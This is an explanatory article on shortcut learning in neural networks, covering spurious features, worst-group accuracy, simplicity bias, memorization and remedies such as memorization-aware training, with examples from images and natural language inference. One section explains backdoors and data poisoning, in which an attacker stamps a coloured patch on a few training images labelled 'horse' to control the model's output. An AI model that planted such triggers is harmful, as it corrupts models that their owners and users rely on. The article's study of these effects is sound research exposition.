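# Shortcut learning and the memorization of spurious triggers in neural networks

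## What are shortcuts, spurious triggers and memorization?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "cow". It learns from labelled examples. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can label most of its training photographs correctly by detecting grass, but then miss a cow on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Networks also learn cues that occur in only a handful of training examples, and an attacker can exploit this tendency by adding a few examples to the training data to control what the finished model does.

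The cow goes back to Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, and the evidence about cows in particular is thin: three photographs, labelled by one commercial image tagger. What they measured properly was wildlife. They took pictures from twenty camera traps, which stay fixed in one place so that the background hardly changes, and tested a classifier at locations it had seen in training and at new ones. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. (A new location also brings a new camera angle and new light, so the background need not account for the whole gap.)

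The animal's shape is a **core feature**, a property of the input that determines the label, even in data from other sources. Grass is a **spurious feature**, a property that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A **shortcut** is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and fails when that correlation no longer holds.

Cows on grass are **majority examples**, training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label; the cow on the beach is a **minority example**. Average accuracy can hide a shortcut because minority examples are few. If 95 out of 100 cows stand on grass, a network that detects only grass still finds 95% of the cows. Researchers therefore often report **worst-group accuracy**. They group the test images by label and spurious feature, and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For the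 network that detects only grass, accuracy on cows on sand would be zero.

Models built after 2018 still have this problem. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) list links between objects and backgrounds among the main weaknesses of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match images with text. Their method exceeds 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a benchmark of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds, with no minority examples in the training data. To their knowledge, no earlier method had done this.

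### How training produces a decision rule

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives one probability per label. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in some labelled examples and computes the **loss**, a number that is large when the correct labels get low probabilities. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. The program then works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. This is a **gradient step**, and training repeats it many times. Any change that raises the probability of the correct label lowers the loss, whether the network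 is responding to the cow in a photo or to the grass around it.

A network's **capacity** is the range of rules it can represent, and modern networks have a large capacity. Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that standard training typically reaches 95 to 100% accuracy on the training data. It usually fits even mislabelled pictures and pictures that show nothing of their class, and it reaches high training accuracy on large datasets with random labels. So a network can represent a rule about grass, a rule about cows and many individual exceptions. Which of these it learns depends largely on which are easiest to learn.

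### Tests from the same source, and tests from another

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. To build a standard benchmark, researchers usually shuffle one pool of data and set part of it aside for testing, so the test examples follow the same distribution as the training examples. Such a test is called i.i.d., short for "independent and identically distributed". If the cows in the pool stand on grass, so do the cows in the test, and a model that detects grass rather than cows will pass. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses data that differ systematically from the training data.

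Geirhos and colleagues sort all possible decision rules by which data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on both but fail on out-of-distribution data, while the intended rule works on all three.

Their demonstration uses a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small three-layer network learns to tell them apart and does well on new images with the same arrangement, but its performance falls to random guessing when position no longer predicts the shape. At least three rules fit the training images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. According to *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the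 same argument in The Gradient, location and shape are both valid solutions under the training set-up, and only people have a strong prior expectation that shape is what matters. Architecture also matters, because according to Geirhos and colleagues, the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, would have prevented it from taking the location shortcut.

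They also describe a real classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

### A correlation in the data and a model's reliance on it

The 2020 definition identifies a shortcut by its scores and conflates shortcuts with spurious correlations. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) treats a spurious correlation as a property of the data and a shortcut as a property of a model. A correlation is spurious when an input feature that is irrelevant to the task occurs with the target, and it becomes a shortcut only if a model bases its decisions on it. Counting the cows on grass shows that a shortcut is available,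 but finding out whether a given network uses it requires an experiment on that network.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model relies on a shortcut. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes two cases from CLIP-type models. In one, the model labeled a water ouzel correctly, but through a shortcut, relying on the water around the bird. In the other, the model mistook a jaguar for a cheetah without using a shortcut, since its attention was on the animal.

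Steinmann and colleagues also ask where the correlation came from. Water birds do live near water, so that correlation is "world-induced". If a photographer's signature happened to appear only on the pictures of water birds, that correlation would be "sampling-induced", meaning it resulted from how somebody collected the pictures. Fairer sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water. The survey notes that relying on shortcuts is also called "Clever Hans behaviour", after the horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading faces. Many papers use "confounder" for shortcuts too, though Steinmann and colleagues would rather keep it for its causal meaning, a common cause of two things.

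### Common or rare, accidental or planted

Grass is a common cue in pictures of cows, but Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, asked what happens when a cue appears in very few training examples. "Rare" describes how often the cue appears in the whole dataset, not how reliably it predicts the label. A pattern that occurs three times in 60,000 images may go with the same label all three times. Rarity matters in practice because, as Yang and colleagues argue, the usual remedies for common cues, such as balancing the groups, do not apply.

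The other distinction is whether someone added the cue on purpose. Steinmann and colleagues draw it for sampling-induced correlations. Together, the two distinctions give four cases.

| | Accidental | Planted |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Grass behind cows | The positions of stars and moons in the toy images of Geirhos and colleagues |
| **Rare** | A pink background behind Tony Blair in one training photograph | A coloured patch on a few training images, all with the label "horse" |

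The photograph of Tony Blair comes from *Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019). They trained a network to recognize faces and computed which regions of an image influenced its answer most. The most influential region was Blair's face in three test photographs, but the background in a training photograph where it was a distinctive pink. Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim when they describe a classifier that leaned towards "Tony Blair" for every image with a pink background. The original example shows reliance on pink only in that one training photograph.

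If the stronger version holds, the pink background is a **spurious trigger**, a specific and usually rare pattern that moves the model towards one output, whether it got into the data by accident or by design. The coloured patch is there by design. An attacker adds it to a small number of training images and labels them all "horse". Training examples that an attacker has altered or added are called **poisoned examples**. If the attack works, the model labels any image with the patch a horse and treats ordinary images normally. A **backdoor** is a trigger and response that someone has deliberately put into a model that behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Cues can also be planted without hostile intent. Steinmann and colleagues mention watermarks that identify a model's owner, and datasets that researchers build to study shortcuts, like the stars and moons.

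Rare triggers don't quite fit the 2020 scheme. Relying on grass raises a network's score on an ordinary test, but relying on a patch that appears on almost no test image does not. The model scores well because it has also learned core features. Even an o.o.d. test will miss the trigger unless the test contains the pattern.

To measure a trigger, then, somebody has to add it to test inputs. Yang and colleagues do this with a **spurious score**. They put a pattern, such as a yellow square in the corner, on a few training images of a target class and train the network. Then they compute the share of test images $x$ for which

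$$f_{\text{target}}(x \text{ with the pattern}) - f_{\text{target}}(x) > \epsilon,$$

where $f_{\text{target}}$ is the predicted probability of the target class and the threshold $\epsilon$ is one divided by the number of classes, so 0.1 for ten digits. Work on backdoors more often reports the **attack success rate**, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model gives the planted response. The two are not interchangeable. A rise from 0.05 to 0.20 counts towards the spurious score, and the model may still give a different answer.

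### Two meanings of memorization

**Example memorization** means that a model is right on a training example only because that example was in the training set. Vitaly Feldman gave the first formal definition, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). For a training algorithm $A$, a training set $S$ and the example $(x_i, y_i)$ it reads

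$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The first term is how often a network $h$ gets the example right after training on the whole dataset, and the second is how often it does so when that example is left out. If networks correctly label a photo of a cow on a beach 90% of the time when they trained on it and 20% of the time when they did not, its score is 0.7. Leaving out each example in turn would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% portions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each picture, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or higher.

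**Verbatim memorization** means that a language model, which predicts text piece by piece, can be made to reproduce a stretch of its training text. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses the common test of giving the model the opening of a training passage and checking whether it produces the exact continuation. The paper distinguishes this from factual memorization (the same content in different words) and stylistic memorization (similar wording, different content).

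This second definition does not include a comparison with a model that never saw the text, and this omission matters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) collected passages that one model could complete word for word and tested them on a second model that had not seen them in training. The second model also completed more than 60% of them. Some of the text was boilerplate, which a model can presumably piece together from similar documents.

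A learned trigger resembles both, since a few training examples have a lasting effect on the model, but it is not exactly either. Yang and colleagues added their yellow square to handwritten zeros. A network would very probably read one of these zeros correctly without having trained on it, because it looks like other zeros, so its memorization score should be close to zero. But after training on the marked zeros, the network gives a higher probability of "zero" to other digits with the square, including ones it has never seen. Feldman and Zhang define the influence of a training example on any input by the same subtraction as above, and memorization is an example's influence on itself. A trigger is a large joint influence of a few examples on every input that contains the pattern.

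Learning a trigger can overlap with memorizing an example. If an attacker plants a single picture of a cat with a patch and the label "horse", the network probably outputs "horse" for that picture only because it trained on it. In that case, it has memorized the example and may also have learned a trigger. Triggers are easier to distinguish from verbatim memorization, because a model with a trigger need not reproduce any training text, and the trigger can work inside sentences that occur nowhere in the training data.

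### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but comes from coincidence or a common cause. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found the causal sense in only 12 of them (4%). The papers more often objected that a correlation does not generalize to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), is harmful (28%) or is not one a human would use (18%). A paper can count in more than one category.

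A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. The height of the tide is correlated with the brightness of the night because both depend on the moon's phase. A statistician would call this correlation spurious, but it is stable and could be used to predict tides fairly well. Online abuse disproportionately targets certain minorities, so a filter that treats any mention of them as a warning sign uses a stable correlation, but it also penalizes innocent posts. Human-likeness is an odd standard for a system that is supposed to outperform doctors. Generalization, the most popular criterion, is incomplete unless we specify which data the correlation must hold on, because for any correlation one can construct a dataset where it fails.

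The definitions at the start are closest to the causal sense as Yang and colleagues define it, in which core features alone determine the label, and core and spurious features together make up the input. Failure on data from another source is evidence that a model relies on a spurious feature, but it is not part of the definition, and neither is harm or human-likeness. The definition also presupposes a task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the plumage spurious. It is easy to agree on the aim for photographs of birds, but much less clear what "determines" the next word of a text, so for language models the boundary between core and spurious features will sometimes be a matter of judgement.

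## Why do networks learn the shortcut first and memorize the exceptions?

A network that detects only grass misclassifies the cow on the beach, and that mistake adds to the training loss. The animal's shape gives the right answer both on the beach and in the field, but the shortcut removes most of the loss early, which leaves only small gradients for learning this core feature. A large network can also fit the remaining mistakes one photograph at a time, without learning the shape at all.

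### A worked example

This example is an illustration with invented numbers. The model is **logistic regression**, which amounts to a network with a single layer and one output. Its inputs have two features. The core feature $x_c$ is $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels, without exception. The spurious feature $x_s$ is $+3$ for grass and $-3$ for sand, and it agrees with the label on 95% of the training examples. The model computes

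$$f = w_c x_c + w_s x_s$$

and gives "cow" the probability $1/(1+e^{-f})$. If $y$ is $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, the **margin** $m = yf$ is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$.

Differentiating this loss shows that an example pushes on a weight in proportion to the size of the feature and to the probability $q$ that the model still gives to the wrong label. Averaged over the training data, the push towards a larger weight is

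$$0.95\,q_{\text{maj}} + 0.05\,q_{\text{min}}$$

for the core feature and

$$3\,(0.95\,q_{\text{maj}} - 0.05\,q_{\text{min}})$$

for the shortcut, where the subscripts stand for majority and minority examples. The minus sign is there because minority examples push the shortcut's weight down.

| | Both weights 0 | Shortcut weight 1, core weight held at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a majority example | 0.69 | 0.05 |
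| Loss on a minority example | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| Push on the core weight | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Push on the shortcut weight | 1.35 | −0.01 |

At the start, the shortcut's weight grows almost three times as fast as the core weight. The model multiplies the shortcut's weight by 3 again when computing its output, so a small training step raises the margin of a majority example about eight times as much through the shortcut as through the core feature.

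In the right-hand column, the core feature is as informative as before, but the push on its weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.09 because the model already classifies 95% of the examples correctly, and those examples have little loss left. Half of the remaining push comes from the 5% of examples in the minority. The shortcut's weight has stopped growing at 0.98, where its contribution to the margin is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$, because the minority examples push it down exactly as hard as the majority examples push it up.

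In **gradient starvation**, which Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed in 2021, one feature brings the loss down, and other predictive features then get too little gradient to develop.

The network learns the shortcut first because of the shortcut's numerical size. If grass and sand were $+1$ and $-1$, the initial pushes would be 0.50 for the core feature and 0.45 for the shortcut, so the network would learn the core feature faster at first. "Size" here stands for whatever makes a feature easy to pick up. In a photograph, for example, the background might fill more of the frame than the animal does.

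### What longer training changes

In this small example, longer training corrects the errors on minority examples. Suppose both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. The model gets all majority examples right after one step, but it gets the minority examples wrong until the core weight exceeds three times the shortcut's weight, which takes about 230 steps. Without the spurious feature, the model would get every example right after one step.

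After that, the shortcut's weight settles at about 0.49, while the core feature's weight keeps growing, but ever more slowly. The shortcut still contributes a fifth as much to the output as the core feature after roughly 36,000 steps, and a tenth as much after roughly 57 million.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed this same arrangement of four kinds of points (cows and camels, each on grass or sand) in general form. They call the effect a **statistical skew**. For linear models without the geometric complication described further down, they prove that the ratio between the two contributions shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. If $p$ is the share of majority examples, the ratio is at most of the order of

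$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t},$$

so a stronger correlation takes longer to fade, and with no correlation ($p = 0.5$) the bound is zero. In the first steps all examples have about the same loss, so the gradient absorbs the correlation in the data. Later gradients point the other way, but by then they are tiny.

To check this on real networks, they had to change the correlation without changing anything else. They took a set of images and made two copies of each, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it contradicting the label. Then they duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature has to come from the proportions. The networks trained on the lopsided set did worse when the spurious feature changed at test time, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10,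 a standard set of small photographs. (The CIFAR-10 version had only 5,000 distinct images, so overall accuracy was low.)

### Simple features come before complicated ones

The two features in the worked example are equally simple, since each is one number that the model can use directly. Real core features are often more complicated than the shortcut. A patch of green is easy to detect, while recognizing the shape of a cow requires detecting many edges in the right arrangement. Gradient descent tends to learn simple features before complicated ones, a tendency called **simplicity bias**, which Shah and colleagues proposed in 2020 as the explanation for shortcut learning. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, this line of work typically assumes that each feature predicts the label perfectly but that the spurious one is simpler, for instance because a straight boundary can separate the classes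 using it.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this tendency for a small non-linear network. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they are equal. Neither number alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label except on a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. All features have the same size, and the core feature, the XOR of the first two numbers, is never wrong, so the shortcut's advantage is that it is simpler.

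The network has two layers and uses the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Both layers train together, by ordinary gradient steps on fresh batches of examples. Unlike LaBonte and Muthukumar, earlier theorists often simplified the network or trained the layers one after the other.

They prove that if exceptions are rare enough and $d$ is large, the trained network is almost certain to get nearly every majority example right and nearly every minority example wrong. This holds after about as much training as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut, an amount that Margalit Glasgow had worked out in 2024. The proof follows the weights through three phases:

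1. In a very short opening phase, the weight that connects the shortcut to each neuron comes to have the same sign as that neuron's output weight.
2. The shortcut then grows exponentially. The XOR component of the weights grows by a similar percentage per step, but the shortcut has a head start of a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of this phase the network's answer depends on the shortcut alone.
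3. In the long final phase the shortcut grows more slowly, because the majority examples have little loss left. The growth of the XOR component shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the typical margin on majority examples. This is the same suppression as in the worked example, now in a non-linear network.

To be "rare enough", the exceptions must make up a share that shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. If the share $\lambda$ stays constant, the shortcut stalls at a margin of $\log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, and XOR can catch up. With 5% exceptions, as in the worked example, that margin is 2.94. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation with a single neuron, but no full proof. By that calculation, cutting the exceptions from 5% to 1% roughly triples the time until XOR overtakes the shortcut,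 if the XOR component starts at 0.01. In simulations with $d = 100$ and a large enough share of exceptions, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, while others continued to respond to the shortcut.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already seen much of this in experiments. Their core and spurious features were both parity functions (products of several $\pm1$ numbers), but the spurious one had fewer factors. According to LaBonte and Muthukumar's summary, the networks learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was easier, and after learning the core feature they still kept the spurious one in a separate group of neurons.

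The theorem covers two-layer networks whose inputs have entries of $\pm1$, with one core feature and one spurious feature. It also assumes that the network never trains on the same example twice, so memorizing an exception could not help. In practice, networks usually train on a fixed dataset, going through it many times.

### A core feature that is both simple and reliable

Reliance on a spurious feature needs no special explanation when the core feature is noisy. If many of the animals are half hidden, for example, the background adds information, and a model that ignored it would be less accurate. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves such a trade-off for regression, where relying on the spurious feature can lower the loss on test data from the same source.

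Nagarajan and colleagues asked why networks rely on the background even when this reason is absent. They studied only tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core feature fully determines the label and has the same distribution in every data source. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the core feature given the label. The model receives the two features separately. Simplicity doesn't explain the reliance on the spurious feature either, because a linear rule on the core feature is enough to predict the label.

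The answer depends on which of the many error-free models training reaches. When a linear model can get every training example right, logistic regression converges in the long run to the **max-margin classifier**. Among the linear models that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this is the one with the smallest **norm**, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. With the four kinds of points in the worked example, this classifier ignores the background entirely.

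Real images of cows differ from each other, however, and the core feature is a long list of numbers. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the norm needed to separate images by core features grows with the number of images. They don't explain why, though they suspect that larger datasets contain more of the rare and difficult cases. Separating a few minority examples by core features therefore takes a smaller norm than separating the whole dataset. They call this gap a **geometric skew**. A classifier can keep its norm smaller by using the background to classify the majority and using the core features only as much as the minority requires.

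Their theorem puts bounds on the damage. Let $r$ be the norm needed for the minority examples divided by the norm needed for all examples, and let the spurious feature be $\pm1$. Then its weight $w_s$ in the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the background then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. If the groups are nearly balanced and $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and the flip has little effect. Unlike the statistical skew, this reliance on the background does not fade with longer training.

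The theorem is about linear models, but the same reasoning fits some failures of deep ones. Nagarajan and colleagues added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images. The line's colour matched the class only in training, and the accuracy of a ResNet (a standard deep image network) fell by about 10% or more when the match disappeared. In another test, on images of cats and dogs, most training images had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, with no correlation between tint and label. Accuracy still dropped by at least about 20% when all the test images were greenish. They traced this failure to a correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels that would not be visible in the pictures.

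### How a large network fits the exceptions

In the worked example, each minority example had a loss of 3.05, about sixty times that of a majority example, and only the core feature could reduce it. With a photograph, a network could also reduce the loss by using details such as a particular fence post, a shadow and the pattern of noise over thousands of pixels. Together, these details identify the photograph uniquely.

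We can extend the illustration to 1,000 training examples, 50 of them in the minority, and give each example a private feature. This feature has a size of about 32 (the square root of 1,000) in its own example and zero in all the others. The size is large because the feature represents thousands of small irregularities combined. At the start, each private feature raises its example's margin about as fast as the core feature does, and the shortcut is faster than both. Once the shortcut's weight has reached 1, a minority example's private feature raises that example's margin about ten times as fast as the core feature does.

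As memorization lowers the loss on the minority examples, the largest remaining push on the core weight disappears. Those examples had also kept the shortcut's weight from growing further, so it can now grow more.

With indefinite training, the model classifies all 1,000 training examples correctly. If we scale the weights so that every training margin is 1, the core feature contributes 0.21, the shortcut contributes 0.64 (−0.64 for minority examples), and the private features make up the difference. New examples have no private features with trained weights, so their margins depend only on the core feature and the shortcut. A new cow on grass still has a margin of 0.85, but a new cow on sand has a margin of about −0.4, and the model classifies it as a camel. Accuracy is 100% on the training data, 95% on new data from the same source, and zero on new minority examples.

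Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, proved a general version of this. Their inputs consist of a core feature, a larger spurious feature and noise, which is many random numbers unique to each example. Without the noise, a linear model trained to convergence relies on the core feature alone. With the noise, the model still classifies the training data perfectly, but it classifies new inputs by the spurious feature. In the limit of many examples, this result holds if the spurious feature agrees with the label more than 50.1% of the time and is large enough for training to pick it up before the noise.

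They conclude that a spurious correlation does not always cause poor generalization by itself, but does when combined with memorization. This holds for models trained to convergence whose core feature is as simple as the spurious one. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network never trains on the same example twice and still fails on the minority, so a shortcut can dominate without memorization when training is limited.

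If memorization is part of the problem, larger networks should do worse, since they can memorize more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). **Overparameterization** means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit its training data without error. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so gender is a spurious feature. During training they gave the minority groups extra weight so each group counted equally in the loss.

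On CelebA, the smallest network got 25.6% of the worst group's test images wrong. Widening the network reduced its training error to zero and improved its average test error, but raised its worst-group error above 60%. On Waterbirds, the only part trained was a logistic regression on top of a fixed network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a small model that still made mistakes on the training data, while models large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. These results depend on the extra weight given to minority groups during training. Under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every model size.

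They argue that training favours solutions that memorize as few examples as possible, because memorizing increases the norm of the weights and a large model that fits all the training data converges to the solution with the smallest norm. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority examples, whereas a model that uses a noisy core feature has to memorize every example where the noise makes that feature point to the wrong label. The number of those examples grows with the whole dataset, so when the majority is large and the core feature is noisy, the shortcut requires less memorization. They prove, for a linear version of the problem, that a large enough model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small one can get less than a quarter wrong. The proof assumes an extreme imbalance, with no more than one exception in about 2,000 examples.

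Simulations supported this account. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the groups equal in size, larger models also did better on the worst group. Removing majority examples helped more than giving minority examples extra weight. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Extra weight on an example does not change the max-margin classifier, but removing examples does, because it leaves fewer examples that a model relying on the core feature would have to memorize.

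So increasing model size hurts when the correlation is strong, the spurious feature is clearer than the core feature, and training continues until no errors remain. The result does not show that large models are worse in general.

### Training that takes memorization into account

Bayat and colleagues also based a remedy on this account, **memorization-aware training** (MAT). Since a network may have memorized its training examples, MAT uses predictions on examples that a network has not trained on. It first trains two auxiliary networks, each on a random half of the data, in a way that encourages reliance on shortcuts. Each network then labels the other half, so every training example gets a held-out prediction.

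Next, a correction adjusts these predictions for how often each one goes with each true label. The main network then trains with an altered loss. Before computing the loss, the training program adds the logarithm of the corrected held-out probabilities to the network's outputs:

$$\text{loss}_i = \ell\big(\text{softmax}(f(x_i) + \log \bar p^{\,\text{ho}}(\cdot \mid x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss, softmax turns the outputs into probabilities, and $\bar p^{\,\text{ho}}$ stands for the corrected held-out probabilities.

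In the cows and camels example, suppose the held-out predictions follow the background and are 95% confident. The added term then gives each majority example a margin of $+2.94$ and each minority example a margin of $-2.94$ before the main network has learned anything. With both weights at zero, the push on the shortcut is $3 \times (0.95 \times 0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.95)$, which is zero, and the push on the core weight is 0.095. The added term already accounts for everything the shortcut could explain, so learning the shortcut would not help the main network.

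Bayat and colleagues tested MAT on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are the spurious feature. CivilComments consists of online comments labelled toxic or not. The image models were pre-trained ResNet-50 networks and the text models were BERT, an early language model. The figures below are average accuracy and worst-group accuracy in per cent. Group labels were available only for choosing the best version of each model after training.

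| Dataset | Training examples | Ordinary training: average / worst group | MAT: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 97.3 / 72.6 | 90.4 / 88.1 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 92.4 / 90.5 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 82.4 / 67.9 | 79.4 / 74.6 |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 83.1 / 69.5 | 84.3 / 74.0 |

The gain is very large on CelebA and modest on the two text datasets, but MAT lowers average accuracy somewhat on three of the four datasets. Its worst-group results are slightly above those of Group DRO, which needs group labels during training. Two competing methods did better on Waterbirds, reaching about 90.5% on the worst group. Without any group labels, MAT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 68.1%, hardly better than the 67.2% from ordinary training.

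They also estimated memorization scores for the Waterbirds images. Under ordinary training, minority images, such as water birds on land, had higher scores than majority images. Under MAT, scores were lower overall and about the same for both groups. This supports the account that networks fit exceptions one by one, though the scores were approximated rather than computed by retraining without each image.

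In a small separate experiment with logistic regression, Bayat and colleagues compared giving some examples extra weight with shifting the model's outputs. Extra weight changed the path of training, but the model still converged to the max-margin classifier. A shift that grew with the model's weights changed both the path and the final classifier. MAT uses a shift fixed in advance and ends training when worst-group validation accuracy stops improving, so its accuracy figures don't show which classifier it would converge to with unlimited training.

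### When memorizing rare examples helps

Vitaly Feldman makes a case for memorization in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). He starts from the observation that natural data have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones. Some of the rare kinds will occur exactly once in the training set, and the model can get other examples of those kinds right only if it fits the one in the training set. It cannot distinguish a rare but genuine example from a mislabelled one, so it has to fit both to get the benefit.

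Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of animal photograph, each making up one in 10,000 of all photographs, and a training set contains 10,000 photographs. About 370 of these kinds will appear in the training set exactly once. Those 370 kinds together account for 3.7% of new photographs, and a training method that did not fit single examples could get all of those photographs wrong.

Feldman and Zhang tested this idea on ImageNet. According to Bayat and colleagues, the tests showed that memorization improved performance on the tail of the distribution, especially where a test image looked much like a memorized training image. Bayat and colleagues accept that memorization can sometimes be essential.

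They try to separate the cases with a small regression task, where a model must recover a curve from noisy points. As in their classification problem, each point also comes with its own random numbers. When these numbers were small, the model learned the curve and used them only to fit the remaining noise, so it still predicted new points well. When they were ten times larger, the model used mostly them to fit the training points and learned the curve only partly. Without them, the model could fit the noise only by distorting the curve it learned, and it predicted new points very poorly.

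The long-tail argument and the results on shortcuts therefore apply to different exceptions and different measures of success. Feldman's argument is about average accuracy on data from the same source, where some examples are so rare that no rule learned from the others would cover them. For instance, a model may have to memorize a single photograph of an unusual breed, but doing so has little effect on its accuracy on other images. Sagawa's and Bayat's results are about worst-group accuracy and exceptions that a core feature would have covered. The cow on the beach has the same shape as the other cows, so memorizing it removes a reason to learn that shape. Sagawa and colleagues' larger networks were more accurate on average but less accurate on the smallest groups.

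Bayat and colleagues point out that the difference between these cases shows only on held-out data. For a shortcut, that data must consist of minority examples, which someone first has to identify.

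## Do current language models and agents still rely on shortcuts?

Minority examples are harder to spot in text than in photographs. Researchers first found them in large numbers in **natural language inference** (NLI), the MultiNLI task of judging how a second sentence (the hypothesis) relates to a first one (the premise). Crowd workers had written the hypotheses for the main datasets, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' word choices often revealed the labels. For a contradiction, workers often used words like "nobody" or "never". For a hypothesis that follows from the premise, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral one they added a purpose, such as catching a stick. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis correctly labeled 67.0%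 of the test examples in SNLI and 53.9% in MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. Full NLI models did far better on the examples that this classifier got right. The best of three scored 93.4% on those SNLI examples and 72.7% on the others, although the others may also be inherently harder.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test built from sentence pairs for which the answer a shortcut would produce is known. The main suspected shortcut was to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made of the same words, although "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge". In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 examples fit that rule and only 261 contradict it. About half of the 261 contain a negation, which a model could learn as a separate cue. Four models, including BERT, answered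 that the hypothesis follows for nearly every pair in HANS. On pairs where that answer was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing, and BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Earlier work had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, so it probably had the grammatical information it needed but didn't use it.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can predict the label from the hypothesis alone in NLI data generated by language models, as they can in data written by people. Classifiers trained on sentences from one language model did much better on sentences from other language models than on human-written ones, so the models may produce similar patterns.

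### Larger models and sentence structure

BERT is small by present standards. Larger models learn from far more text, but in those that researchers have tested, size alone has not eliminated the reliance on such cues.

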